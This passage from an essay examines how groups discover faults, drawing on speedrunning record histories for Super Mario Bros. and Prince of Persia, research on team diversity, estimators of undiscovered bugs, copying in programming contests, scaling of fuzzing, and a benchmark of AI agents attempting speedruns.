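People may also stop finding bugs because they have stopped looking. In months when new programmes opened, existing ones received fewer reports, about 1.2 fewer per launch in the simplest of the four statistical models. Some researchers were evidently leaving for easier targets, and they may have left findable bugs behind. The data also don't include how many hours anyone spent. The decline of t^−0.40 is slower than 1/t, but it is measured in weeks, and the number of people searching changed from week to week, so it neither confirms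 nor contradicts the law.

So the study is consistent with the idea that variety matters, but does not come close to proving it. A convincing test would give groups of different sizes the same software and the same total number of hours. The study's most useful evidence is probably the movement between programmes, because the same people did badly on an old target and well on a new one. But that could also be because a new programme still has all its easy bugs.

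### Do varied groups beat expert ones?

The bounty study compares larger groups with smaller ones. Hong and Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*: a random group of competent people can do better than a group of the same size made up of the best. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". Companies, universities and political theorists have relied on the claim since, and mathematicians and philosophers have attacked it.

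Their evidence comes mainly from a simulation. A circle has 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and the team stops when no member can improve on the result. Of the 1,320 possible solvers, teams of the ten best reached an average value of 92.56 over 50 trials, and teams of ten chosen at random reached 94.53.

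The best solvers lose because they are too alike. Most of their lists contain the same steps, the ones that suit that particular circle, so the whole team gets stuck in the same places. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with teams of nine. In one run, every member of the top team had both 4 and 12 in their list. The random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 circles, but only by about two points on average.

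Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, but Thompson shows in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces each stand for a different problem solver, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the answer. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the fifty best results are kept, these will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The mixed group wins only because the other group is one solver repeated fifty times.

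Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions the result needs, including the endless supply of copies. He then replaces some of them with assumptions he considers more realistic and proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity. Whether ability or diversity wins depends on the assumptions, so neither theorem shows how to choose a team.

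Thompson also objects to the simulation. When she picked teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team, so she attributes the result to randomness. Grim and colleagues reply that later work has found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones. They object instead to the word "best", because a solver who does well on a circle of random values has been lucky and will probably do no better than anyone else on the next circle. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, some solvers did well on one circle after another, and teams of these experts usually beat the more varied teams.

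*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after another replication, that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives two conditions under which a random group tends to be more varied than a group of experts: a rugged landscape and many possible search methods. Glitch hunting seems to meet both, since a tiny change in the position of an analogue stick can ruin a trick, and players can approach a wall in many ways. But skill also carries over from one game to the next, and the code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* depended on someone with expert knowledge of its graphics chip.

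Hong and Page were writing about an employer who must choose 20 people, but an open community can include the 20 best and thousands of others. The case for a crowd therefore needs only the obvious fact left over from Thompson's corrected theorem, that the best searcher together with people who search differently will find more than several copies of the best searcher. How much more depends on the target and on whether people share what they find, as the solvers in the simulation always do.

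### Estimating what nobody has found

A crowd's results also contain clues about what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of attack that have turned up only once. Suppose people have recorded 1,000 successful attacks on a system and sorted them into kinds, and 90 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 90 divided by 1,000, or 9%.

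Each of the 90 successes that were the only one of their kind would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. They make up 9% of the successes, and the next success should have about the same chance of being new. If each success counts as one attempt, this 9% is an estimate of the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^t that doesn't require knowing any of the individual probabilities. If the 1,000 successes took 50,000 attempts, the chance of finding a new kind on the next attempt is 90 in 50,000, or 0.18%.

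The 9% does not measure how many kinds remain undiscovered, which could be a handful of moderately rare ones or thousands that almost never appear. The estimate holds only if the next searcher behaves like the previous ones. If hundreds of people repeat a popular trick, total successes rise while the number of kinds found only once barely changes, so the system looks more thoroughly explored than it is. Sorting finds into broad categories also lowers the estimate, because fewer kinds then appear only once.

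Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a program and another, working separately, finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 100 in total (40 × 30 / 12). The teams found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 are still undiscovered.

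The estimate assumes that the second team's finds are a fair sample of all the faults, but some faults are much easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, suppose the program has 20 easy faults and 200 hard ones. The first team finds all 20 easy faults and the second finds 10 of them. Each team also finds 20 of the hard faults, and by chance they share about 2. The teams have again found 40 and 30 faults, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 220. Adding another thousand faults that neither team could find would not change the estimate.

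Variety has the opposite effect and can make the estimate far too high. If one team tests the walls and the other tests the menus, they may find almost none of the same faults, even when few are left. Patching also inflates the estimate. A reader commented under Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) that the method works best for people who have no interest in fixing the flaws. If a developer repairs the first team's faults before the second team starts, the overlap falls to zero and the formula gives no answer. A red team that uses either estimate to decide when to stop must therefore keep the target unchanged and record repeated finds as well as new ones.

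## How finds are shared, copied and refined

Players usually build on earlier attempts, which the arithmetic of rare faults leaves out. A speedrunner who wants a record watches the best existing run, learns its route and techniques, and changes something. If the change saves time, the next runner copies the new version and looks for another change. Leaderboards require video as proof, so anyone can study the method they have to beat.

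### Sixteen years of *Super Mario Bros.*

On 24 December 2010, Andrew Gardikis, known as andrewg, finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4:59.690, the first any% run under five minutes. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished it in 4:54.299. Runners improved the record 38 times in those sixteen years, taking 5.391 seconds off it. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record*, Niftski's run is two frames slower than a perfect run, which players believe would take 4:54.265.

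| Date | Record | Runner | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2010 | 4:59.690 | andrewg | First run under five minutes |
| 25 June 2014 | 4:57.693 | Blubbler | Bullet Bill glitch in level 8-2 |
| 14 January 2016 | 4:57.427 | darbian | Bullet Bill glitch and "fast 4-2" in the same run |
| 4 October 2016 | 4:57.194 | Kosmic | Flagpole glitch in 1-1 and 4-1 |
| 20 October 2017 | 4:56.528 | darbian | Flagpole glitch in 8-3 |
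| 25 September 2018 | 4:55.913 | Kosmic | A quicker way to the warp zone in 1-2 |
| 13 November 2020 | 4:55.430 | Niftski | A faster Bullet Bill glitch |
| 7 April 2021 | 4:54.948 | Niftski | Flagpole glitch in 8-1 |
| 6 September 2023 | 4:54.631 | Niftski | "Lightning 4-2" |
| 31 October 2026 | 4:54.299 | Niftski | Better play in 8-4, the last level |

Runners use two hidden warp zones, so an any% run covers only 8 of the 32 levels. In all but the last, the next level can begin only when an internal counter resets, which happens every 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. Players compare this to a bus that leaves at fixed times. Finishing a level slightly sooner doesn't shorten the run unless Mario catches an earlier bus. A change that saves ten frames in a level may therefore make no difference until somebody finds another eleven. The last level has no such counter, so every frame saved there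 shortens the run.

Many of the records combine techniques from several people. In July 2013, andrewg set a record with fast 4-2, a difficult trick that makes a pipe in level 4-2 lead to the warp zone, so Mario doesn't have to climb a vine. A year later, Blubbler took the record without andrewg's trick by using a glitch in 8-2, in which Mario bounces off a flying bullet and skips the animation at the end of the level. In January 2016, darbian combined both tricks in one record. He succeeded at andrewg's trick about 3% of the time and at Blubbler's about 10%, so if the two were independent, about one attempt in 330 would include both. In April he improved his time to 4:57.260 and said he had reached his potential in the category.

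### Two tricks that seemed to need a computer

Six months later, darbian was 0.38 seconds faster, because someone else had found a way to do the flagpole glitch by hand. Most levels end at a flagpole, where Mario lowers the flag before walking to the castle. If he touches the pole while he is inside the block at its foot, the game skips the lowering of the flag, which usually saves 21 frames.

Tool-assisted runs already used this glitch, but it depends on Mario's position to within a fraction of a pixel, and players thought it was impossible in real time. A glitch hunter called sockfolder wrote a program that searched through Mario's possible movements and found a method that people could perform consistently. A video of it appeared in September 2016. Kosmic used the method in a record on 4 October, and darbian took the record back two days later. Runners then spent years working the glitch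 into harder levels. In 2021, Niftski used it in 8-1 to achieve the first run under 4:55.

Lightning 4-2, a still faster version of the 4-2 trick, took longer to reach a record. HappyLee, a maker of tool-assisted runs, proposed it in 2018. It required a jump on one exact frame after Mario had clipped into a wall, and players considered it too hard for a real run. KingOfJonnyBoy then found a different method, in which Mario bumps a coin block and jumps off a wall to reach the pipe. Niftski first tried this method in a run in 2021, and it appeared in a record in September 2023.

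The trick saves 21 frames, but the record fell by only ten because Niftski played the last level, 8-4, about 11 frames slower than in his previous record. The run matched the best tool-assisted run in every earlier level and lost 22 frames to it in 8-4. Since then, runners have been able to save time only in 8-4, and eight more records have cut the 22-frame gap to two.

Players already know how to do every part of a perfect run, but they have yet to do it all in one attempt. *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) reported in August that players had played level 8-4 perfectly hundreds of times in practice. LeKukie, who held the record at the time, had also played from 4-2 to the end without missing a frame.

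The 4:54.265 comes from a 2019 tool-assisted run that follows the rules for human players. It is the fastest known time under those rules, though not a proven minimum, and it beat the previous best by one frame. An older tool-assisted run took 4:54.032, but it relies on pressing left and right at the same time, which an ordinary controller doesn't allow.

### How quickly improvements shrink

Of the 38 improvements to the *Super Mario Bros.* record, the first 19 saved 3.78 seconds and the other 19 saved 1.61. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found a similar decline across many games. They took the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com and kept every category that had at least 50 world records by October 2022, which gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records. If R_t is the t-th record in a category, their model is:

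log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

Here α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how fast later improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes that these vary around a common average, so that a category with few records can borrow information from the others. Without the random term, the formula becomes:

log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = e^α × t^β

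For small improvements, this is roughly the fraction by which the record falls. It shrinks as a power of t, the record's number, with exponent β.

When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category, the average α was −2.029 and the average β was −1.297. With these values, the first improvement cuts the record by 12.3% (e^−2.029 = 0.131, and e^−0.131 = 0.877), and the tenth cuts it by about 0.7% (0.131 × 10^−1.297 = 0.0066). If a game's first record is ten minutes, the typical first improvement saves 74 seconds and the tenth saves about three.

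A fit to the first 50 records gives a slower decline, with an exponent of −0.934. The typical first improvement is then 8%, the tenth about 1% and the 49th 0.22%. In a run as long as Niftski's, 0.22% would be 0.65 seconds. His latest record saved a twentieth of that, so *Super Mario Bros.* is much closer to its limit than the typical game in the data. The data include only categories with at least 50 records, so they also leave out games that players soon stopped improving.

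Players can't work out a game's limit from the trend. If β is below −1, the records level off under the formula, at about 60% of the first record for the values from the ten-record fit. If β is −1 or higher, the records eventually fall to zero, which is impossible. The two estimates of β lie on opposite sides of −1. Players know roughly how low the *Super Mario Bros.* record can go because they understand how the game works and can compare their times with tool-assisted runs.

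In Erdil and Sevilla's data, the waits between successive records are either constant or grow slowly. They would grow faster if every attempt were an independent draw from the same range of possible times. A record in the best 10% would then take about ten attempts to beat. The new record would typically be in the best 5%, so the next would take about 20 attempts. Erdil and Sevilla prove that under this model each wait is eventually about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

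*Super Mario Bros.* fits their finding. The first 19 improvements after December 2010 took seven years and nine months, and the next 19 took eight years and one month. If attempts had been independent and made at a steady rate, the second set would have taken about 180 million times as long as the first. Refinement is the obvious explanation, because runners who copy the latest methods start from a better range of times than earlier runners did. More runners and more practice must also have helped. Erdil and Sevilla discuss a model in which the number of possible combinations of techniques grows exponentially, but they point out that almost any series of records will fit if the rate of attempts can vary freely.

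Individual improvements vary widely in size. The model's 95% range runs from about a seventh of the typical improvement to seven times as much, so the tenth improvement to a record could be anything from 0.1% to almost 5%. When Erdil and Sevilla used the first ten records to predict the later ones, the model's average error was 0.591%, compared with 0.768% for a forecast that the record would never change. The model was barely better on a measure that gives large errors more weight (3.203% against 3.332%), because it missed the few big jumps.

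A few of the 25 categories also show a break in the trend, where slow progress suddenly becomes much faster. This happened in *The Wind Waker* in 2019, when players got past the barrier. No category clearly has two breaks, so there are too few examples to test a theory of when they happen. For the developer of a game or other software, slow progress by attackers is therefore weak evidence that nothing large is left to find.

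### Copying the leader in programming contests

A leaderboard records the changes that worked but not the ones that failed. The best evidence on failed changes comes from programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Participants had a week to write the best program they could for a problem that was too hard to solve exactly, such as planning routes for several rovers on Mars. A computer scored each entry and the site then published the code, so anyone could copy the leading program, change one line and submit it under their own name.

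*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests. By the end of a contest, the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first, but only about 6% of entries improved on the leader. Most people copied. Half the entries were nearly identical to the leader at the time, and fewer than 4% consisted mostly of new code.

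In the study, a tweak is a small change to the leading program, and a leap is a very different program. Among the entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. Successful leaps gained about eleven times as much as successful tweaks on average (0.0033 against 0.0003, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores in a contest). Most leaps failed, some of them badly.

People submitted only two or three times as many tweaks as leaps, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely to take the lead. But a successful leap gained eleven times as much, so the average leap, including failures, contributed roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as the average tweak. Tweaks still accounted for around 60% of the total improvement because so many more of them succeeded. Leaps also take much longer to write, and their average gain depends heavily on a few very large successes. A failed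 leap used up only its author's time, since everyone else could carry on from the existing leader.

As people copied one another, their entries became less varied. Miu and colleagues found fewer distinct lines of code in successive batches of entries as each contest went on. Copying also combined ideas. Nine out of ten entries borrowed directly from five or fewer recent ones, but those had borrowed from others, so the average entry contained lines that had first appeared in 49 different entries. Similarly, runners who now use both the flagpole glitch and Lightning 4-2 in one run depend on a chain of people, most of whom they needn't have copied directly.

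*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a second analysis of the same contests, found that 22% of the 1,964 participants took the lead at least once. People who always copied the leader or never copied seldom took the lead. The most successful people mostly stayed close to the leader's entry but sometimes tried something very different. Participants also copied former leaders more than they copied other people, even when the former leader's latest entry wasn't the best available and after accounting for its score. Reputation can therefore lead people to copy methods that don't merit it, although former leaders may also have had good ideas that their scores did not yet reflect.

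The contests resemble speedrunning in having a clear score and a public leader to copy, but they are evidence about it only by analogy. A contestant could copy a program perfectly in seconds, whereas a runner who copies a trick may need months of practice and still fail most of the time. The contests also lasted a week, and every entry had to do the same task, so nobody could find an entirely new use for a program. In a game, a new glitch can open up previously unreachable areas and give players more things to try, so variety may rise as well as fall.

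### When everyone can see everything

Falling variety does no harm once a group has found the best approach, but a group that copies its leader may settle before finding it. Lazer and Friedman simulated this in 2007. Each simulated searcher had one solution to a difficult problem and could see the solutions of the searchers it was linked to. It copied a linked searcher's solution if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Groups in which every searcher was linked to all the others improved faster at first, but groups with fewer links found better solutions in the end. In the fully linked groups, every searcher soon had the same solution, and the search got stuck when no small change could improve it.

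Derex and Boyd tested a similar idea on people. As Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes, 144 students in Montpellier worked at computers in groups of six to find a cure for an imaginary virus. Everyone started with the same six ingredients, which they could mix to make new ones that could be mixed in turn. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* explains that there were two separate lines of discovery, and that the most powerful cure needed the final ingredient from both.

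In the fully connected groups, everyone saw what all the others had made after each round. The partly connected groups worked in three pairs, and *Collective minds* reports that these pairs exchanged members twice during the experiment. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that none of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, but 58% of the partly connected ones did. When everyone could see an early success, they all tended to follow the same approach. The pairs could follow different approaches, and when they exchanged members, people who knew about different approaches could meet.

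The experiment had only 24 groups, though the difference between the two kinds of group was large. A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the task so that a group had to keep two lines going. If the best cure had been at the end of a single line, full sharing would probably have been an advantage. Complete isolation would have failed too, because nobody could have combined the two lines without learning of both. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) modelled larger populations and found that knowledge accumulated fastest when the population was partly divided.

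More recent work suggests that what people share also matters. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated ten players of a game in which combining two elements, such as water and fire, can produce a third. They used a language model to write and improve rules for what each player should tell the others. The best rules took account of what players already knew. For example, a rule might have a player report a failed combination only to players who had both ingredients and might otherwise try it. The best set of rules led to 37% more discoveries than the best of the standard arrangements, which included fixed pairs, pairs with visits and random networks. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the same contacts and timing but chose the messages at random.

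The players were simulated and could take in at most 20 messages per step, so the 37% figure may not apply to people. But real people have limited attention too, and a message to the right person can be more useful than an announcement to everyone. A community that kept a list of who understood which chip might not have had to rely on 100th_Coin hearing about the *Super Mario Bros.* problem by chance on Kosmic's stream.

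Each game has its own speedrunning community, but glitch hunters carry tricks from one to another. This leaves speedrunning partly divided, though nobody planned it that way. Within a game, the record videos connect everyone, and top runners soon converge on the same route. Not everyone follows them. For example, threecreepio worked on code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* even though it wasn't likely to save any time.

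From 2004, MathWorks gave participants in its contests two days to develop their own approaches before they could copy anyone. On the first day they saw no scores, not even their own. On the second they saw only how their entries ranked, and on the third the site made everyone's code and scores visible. Miu and colleagues left the first two days out of their analysis, so it doesn't show whether the delay led to better programs. A company that hires people to attack its software could try a similar delay, since it can decide when they see each other's finds.

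### Why people share, and why they hold back

Whoever publishes a new technique also gives it to their rivals. Gulley, who worked on the contests at MathWorks and is an author of both studies, gives an example in *In Praise of Tweaking*. Someone who knows a faster way to write a list of ten numbers can change that one line of the leading program and go straight into first place. According to Gulley, participants complained about such tweaks more than anything else, especially when they had just lost the lead to one. They argued about who deserved credit for a program and who was "just a tweaker". They could name the entry they had built on, but some may have chosen to hide it.

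Gulley thinks tweaks also kept people coming back. A few minutes' work could put someone's name at the top of the page, and the person they had displaced would often work hard to get back there. Winners received little more than a T-shirt, which he thinks helped the contests work: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." He had no contest with large prizes for comparison, so this is an experienced organiser's opinion.

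Groups of speedrunners also take on time-consuming tasks for no measurable financial gain, according to *Why Speed Matters* (Escobar-Lamanna, 2019), a study based on interviews with runners. They sometimes help their competitors. LeKukie began in Brazil with an emulated copy of the game on a PlayStation 2 and a controller that responded late. When he got a real console, he set a record in *The Lost Levels* almost immediately but lost it because Brazilian consoles run slightly slower than others. Walker reports that other community members then gave him a standard console and recording equipment, and that he took the *Super Mario Bros.* record in June 2026.

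On 30 September 2025, the woodworking company Wyrmwood offered $5,000 and a Mario-themed table to whoever held the *Super Mario Bros.* record on 1 January 2026. averge11 won with a run on 18 December. Runners broke the record three times in the three months before the deadline, after breaking it twice in the previous nine months, and didn't break it again until June. The prize may well have encouraged them, but Niftski and averge11 had already begun taking the record from each other in August.

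A prize with a deadline also gives runners a reason to keep a new technique to themselves until the last few days, when nobody has time to learn it. In the MathWorks contests, an entrant could do the same by submitting a program just before the close. Runners on a permanent leaderboard gain less from secrecy, because they get credit for a record only by publishing a video, and rivals can start copying the technique that day. A bug bounty, by contrast, pays for a report that other researchers may never see.

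Competitors can also disagree about which methods the rules should allow. From October 2025, *Super Mario Bros.* runners could switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run, and both Niftski and averge11 did so. In February 2026, someone proposed a ban, and a majority voted for it. The two rivals acted as consultants on the vote, though neither was a moderator. In March, Niftski alleged in a video that the vote was rigged to hold back his progress. The community reversed the ban in July after further feedback from players, and Niftski retook the record on 13 August.

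## Tools that make each attempt cheaper

In his January 2016 record in *Super Mario Bros.*, darbian combined two difficult tricks that would both work in only about one run in 330. In an emulator that can save the game's state, he could have managed both in about 43 tries of a few seconds each. He would have repeated the first trick until it worked, which takes 33 tries on average, saved the game, and repeated the second trick from there, which takes ten.

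A savestate is a saved copy of the machine's memory. It lets a player retry each difficult moment separately, so the tries needed for each one add up instead of multiplying. If a run requires ten tricks that each work one time in ten, all ten will work in only one run out of ten billion, but a player who saves after each success needs about 100 tries. Savestates also let players control luck, because many games calculate "random" events partly from the player's inputs. A player can reload, press a button one frame later and get a different result.

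Tool-assisted speedruns began in the 1990s with a modified version of *Doom* that could record in slow motion and over several sessions. Most makers now use frame advance, which pauses the emulator after every frame until the player chooses the next buttons. This allows more precise timing than a person could manage in real time, and some glitches require that precision. In the Super Nintendo version of *Prince of Persia*, a player can quit from the pause menu on the last frame before the hero enters a new room. The game then runs one more frame while half shut down and draws some loose rubble in the wrong place. If the hero is touching the rubble during that frame, the game overwrites part of its own memory, sometimes including the current level number. *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (2026) uses this to skip 15 levels in the first minute. A player called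 mintlody showed the glitch in 2014, but nobody began to study it properly until 2018.

Most failed attempts look alike on the screen. A memory viewer shows the numbers the game stores, such as a character's exact position and speed, so a player can tell that one attempt missed by less than a pixel and another by ten. The player can then improve a trick gradually before it has ever worked. Players can also get ideas for new tricks from these numbers. *Ocarina of Time* identifies each item by a number, and *Automating Speedrun Routing* describes a technique called Reverse Bottle Adventure, in which players who know these numbers can add or remove particular items in the hero's inventory.

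Decompiled code shows why the numbers change. A player can start from the result they want and work backwards through every line that could produce it. If no line could, they can stop looking, as the *Super Mario 64* players did with the upwarp.

### 837 billion attempts at *Prince of Persia*

The original *Prince of Persia*, released for DOS in 1990, gives the player an hour to rescue the princess. *[TAS] Prince of Persia (DOS, 1990) any% by eien86 in 12:09.333* explains how a run from 2021 did it in about a fifth of that time. The game's runners had already used savestates to test new tricks without losing much time. eien86 then went through the game frame by frame with a memory debugger and found ways to skip large parts of levels 7 and 8.

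In level 7, eien86 gets an enemy guard to slide backwards through a set of blades and then fall two storeys. The guard survives the fall because the prince leaves the room and comes back. The prince can then use the guard to get through a closed door. This requires perfect timing and a lot of luck, and eien86 thinks nobody could have discovered it without the tools. Once players knew about the two skips, they worked out easier versions that people could perform. Challenger found that the skips also worked in the Sega CD version.

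eien86 also used brute force. Other programmers had made an open-source version of the game, and he used it to build a search program called Jaffar, after the villain. The program tries every possible move from the starting position, then every possible move from each of the positions that result, and so on. It helps that the game normally runs at only 12 frames a second. With four choices per frame, one second of play has about 17 million possible sequences, compared with 10^36 in *Super Mario Bros.* But two seconds have 280 trillion. Many sequences lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but eien86 still had to run the program on a supercomputer and confine it to a route that players had already chosen.

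Within that route, the program found the fastest movements, including a better jump in level 6. The finished run was 28 seconds faster than the human record and 10 seconds faster than the sum of the best human times for each segment. But the program did not find the skips in levels 7 and 8, which a person found by examining the game's memory. eien86 thought an improved version could search 10 to 100 times more widely and might find skips itself.

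Such programs also take a lot of preparation. According to TASVideos, a run of the Nintendo version took about five weeks of work, including mapping the game's memory, writing scripts for each level and rewriting them after each discovery. The program then tried about 350,000 positions a second. A person who reloaded every five seconds would need about 20 days without a break to try as many positions as the program tried in one second.

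A program can search for a route and leave the exact inputs to the player. In the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever*, a runner called JaV used a program to look for the quickest order in which to visit the checkpoints. JaV first removed the connections between checkpoints that looked impossible, then test-drove the routes the program suggested. This led to better leaderboard times, which *Automating Speedrun Routing* calls a rare success for the method.

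TASVideos measures effort in re-records, which are roughly the number of times the maker loaded a savestate and continued from there. Challenger's seven-minute run took 62,095, or a little over two per frame. The average for published runs is 209,499, according to TASVideos, but a few enormous counts inflate it. A 76-second run of *Sprilo*, also by eien86, has 718 million, or about 157,499 per frame, while a 21-minute run of *Orb-3D* has two.

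For *Prince of Persia*, eien86 reported 836,877,925,474 re-records. His version of the game lacked a copy-protection screen, and the site doesn't accept modified games. On 4 June 2021 he submitted another run, two thirds of a second slower. *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53* (eien86, 2021) lists 172 re-records for it, presumably because the emulator counted only the savestates he loaded himself. The person who first proposed the site's statistics page now considers the counts useless. In the forum post *Movie statistics and rerecords*, he complains that programs generate 99.9% of the re-records in some runs, and that makers have lost or falsified the counts in others. Re-record counts show how many attempts tools make possible, but they don't measure how hard a glitch was to find.

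### Why new faults cost more than old ones

Programmers use brute force on ordinary software too, through fuzzing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) attributes fuzzing's popularity to its simplicity and its record of finding real vulnerabilities. The simplest fuzzers, called blackbox fuzzers, generate inputs without looking inside the program. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer saves it and makes further changes to it. The saved inputs are a little like savestates, because the fuzzer can continue from a promising point, and the record of the code reached reveals near misses, as a memory viewer does.

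From the end of 2016, Google used more than 25,000 machines to fuzz its own software and other people's open-source projects. By 2020 they had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in the open-source projects. The machines found fewer new bugs as programmers fixed the old ones, so it was unclear how much adding machines would help. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tried to find out by running two popular greybox fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs.

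They ran most of the programs for six hours at a time and repeated each test between 4 and 20 times, which took more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, rather than running each test on different numbers of machines. For example, if one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would have found it after one minute. This is optimistic because it assumes that all the machines share every useful input instantly.

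Fuzzers running on 512 simulated machines found in under a minute what one machine had taken almost six hours to find. This follows from how the machines were simulated. Adding machines helped much less with finding new vulnerabilities. In eight-minute tests of 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability, 32 machines found only about four more vulnerabilities than one machine did. Each additional vulnerability required roughly twice as many machines.

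Böhme and Falk explain the difference with baseball cards. A collector who buys twice as many packs every day builds the same collection in half the time, but each new card is harder to find than the last. For a single known fault, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of success until success becomes likely.

The arithmetic of rare faults gives the same result. If faults are spread evenly across levels of rarity, each doubling of the attempts brings the same number of new faults. The rule fails if all the faults are equally rare or if only one is left. Böhme and Falk present it as a pattern in their data and hope others will test it.

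Results for some programs were worse than the rule predicts. For Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, by one measure. In libxml2, a library that reads XML documents, progress suddenly sped up when the fuzzer ran for longer, much as it did in *The Wind Waker* once players got past the barrier.

The rule seems to favour defenders. Suppose a company finds nothing new with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million and fixes them. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more, and might not find that many. But an attacker with a better fuzzer could find them with far fewer machines. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner they quote, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of changing the inputs can reduce the computation needed to find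 a bug by orders of magnitude. Similarly, a memory debugger can make each of a speedrunner's attempts more likely to succeed, whereas a supercomputer just allows more attempts.

Changing the files a fuzzer starts from can also help. One team had almost stopped finding bugs in the compiler for Solidity, a programming language used for blockchains. They had been starting from one set of test files, and when they added the rest, they found several new bugs, including some in a component they hadn't been fuzzing.

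In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 greybox fuzzers reached far more code when they shared useful inputs with each other. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

### AI agents with 200 attempts

Fuzzers and search programs follow fixed rules, but an AI agent can look at a failed attempt and decide what to change. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this in nine games. In the main tests, the agent writes a list of inputs for every frame from the start to the goal. A program plays them back and reports how many frames the run took or, if it failed, how far it got. The agent then edits the list and tries again. It gets 200 turns in most games, 100 in *Civilization* and 50 in *Astray*, a maze game. The goals are short, such as the first level of a platform game or the first badge in *Pokémon*.

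No agent matched the human record in any of the nine games within this budget, and on average even the best took more than twice as long. The agents did best on simple platformers. In *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, the best runs were less than 20% slower than the record. In *Pokémon*, the best agent, which chose its inputs from screenshots as it played, took about four times as long as the human record (160,021 frames against about 40,435). Other agents had 200 turns to edit that run, but none made it more than 1% faster. In *Mario Kart 64*, the human record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, and none of the agents took it.

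Agents that started with a working route usually stayed close to it, even when it was very slow. The table shows how many frames four models needed to finish the first level of *SuperTux*. The route they received took 9,498 frames.

| Model | From scratch | Starting from the slow route | From the slow route, with up to 200 trials per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
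| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Five of the six models finished the level about four or five times faster when they tried it from scratch than when they started from the slow route. The sixth, GLM 5.2, could finish only if it had a route to copy. The groups in Lazer and Friedman's simulation also settled too early on a solution they had copied.

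The last column comes from a separate test, in which agents could try up to 200 versions privately in each turn before submitting one. All four abandoned the slow route. With only one trial per turn, a bold change that fails uses up the whole turn, so small edits are probably safer. With 200, many bold changes can fail without using up the turn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record, about two seconds behind. In *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% after about 220,000 trials over 114 hours.

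The standard budget of 200 attempts is a severe limit, since the makers of tool-assisted runs often use tens of thousands and can build on decades of other people's work. The models also date from around the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better. One agent made an expert tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* from 2003 three frames faster in 200 turns, but players had beaten that run long before.

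### A private copy

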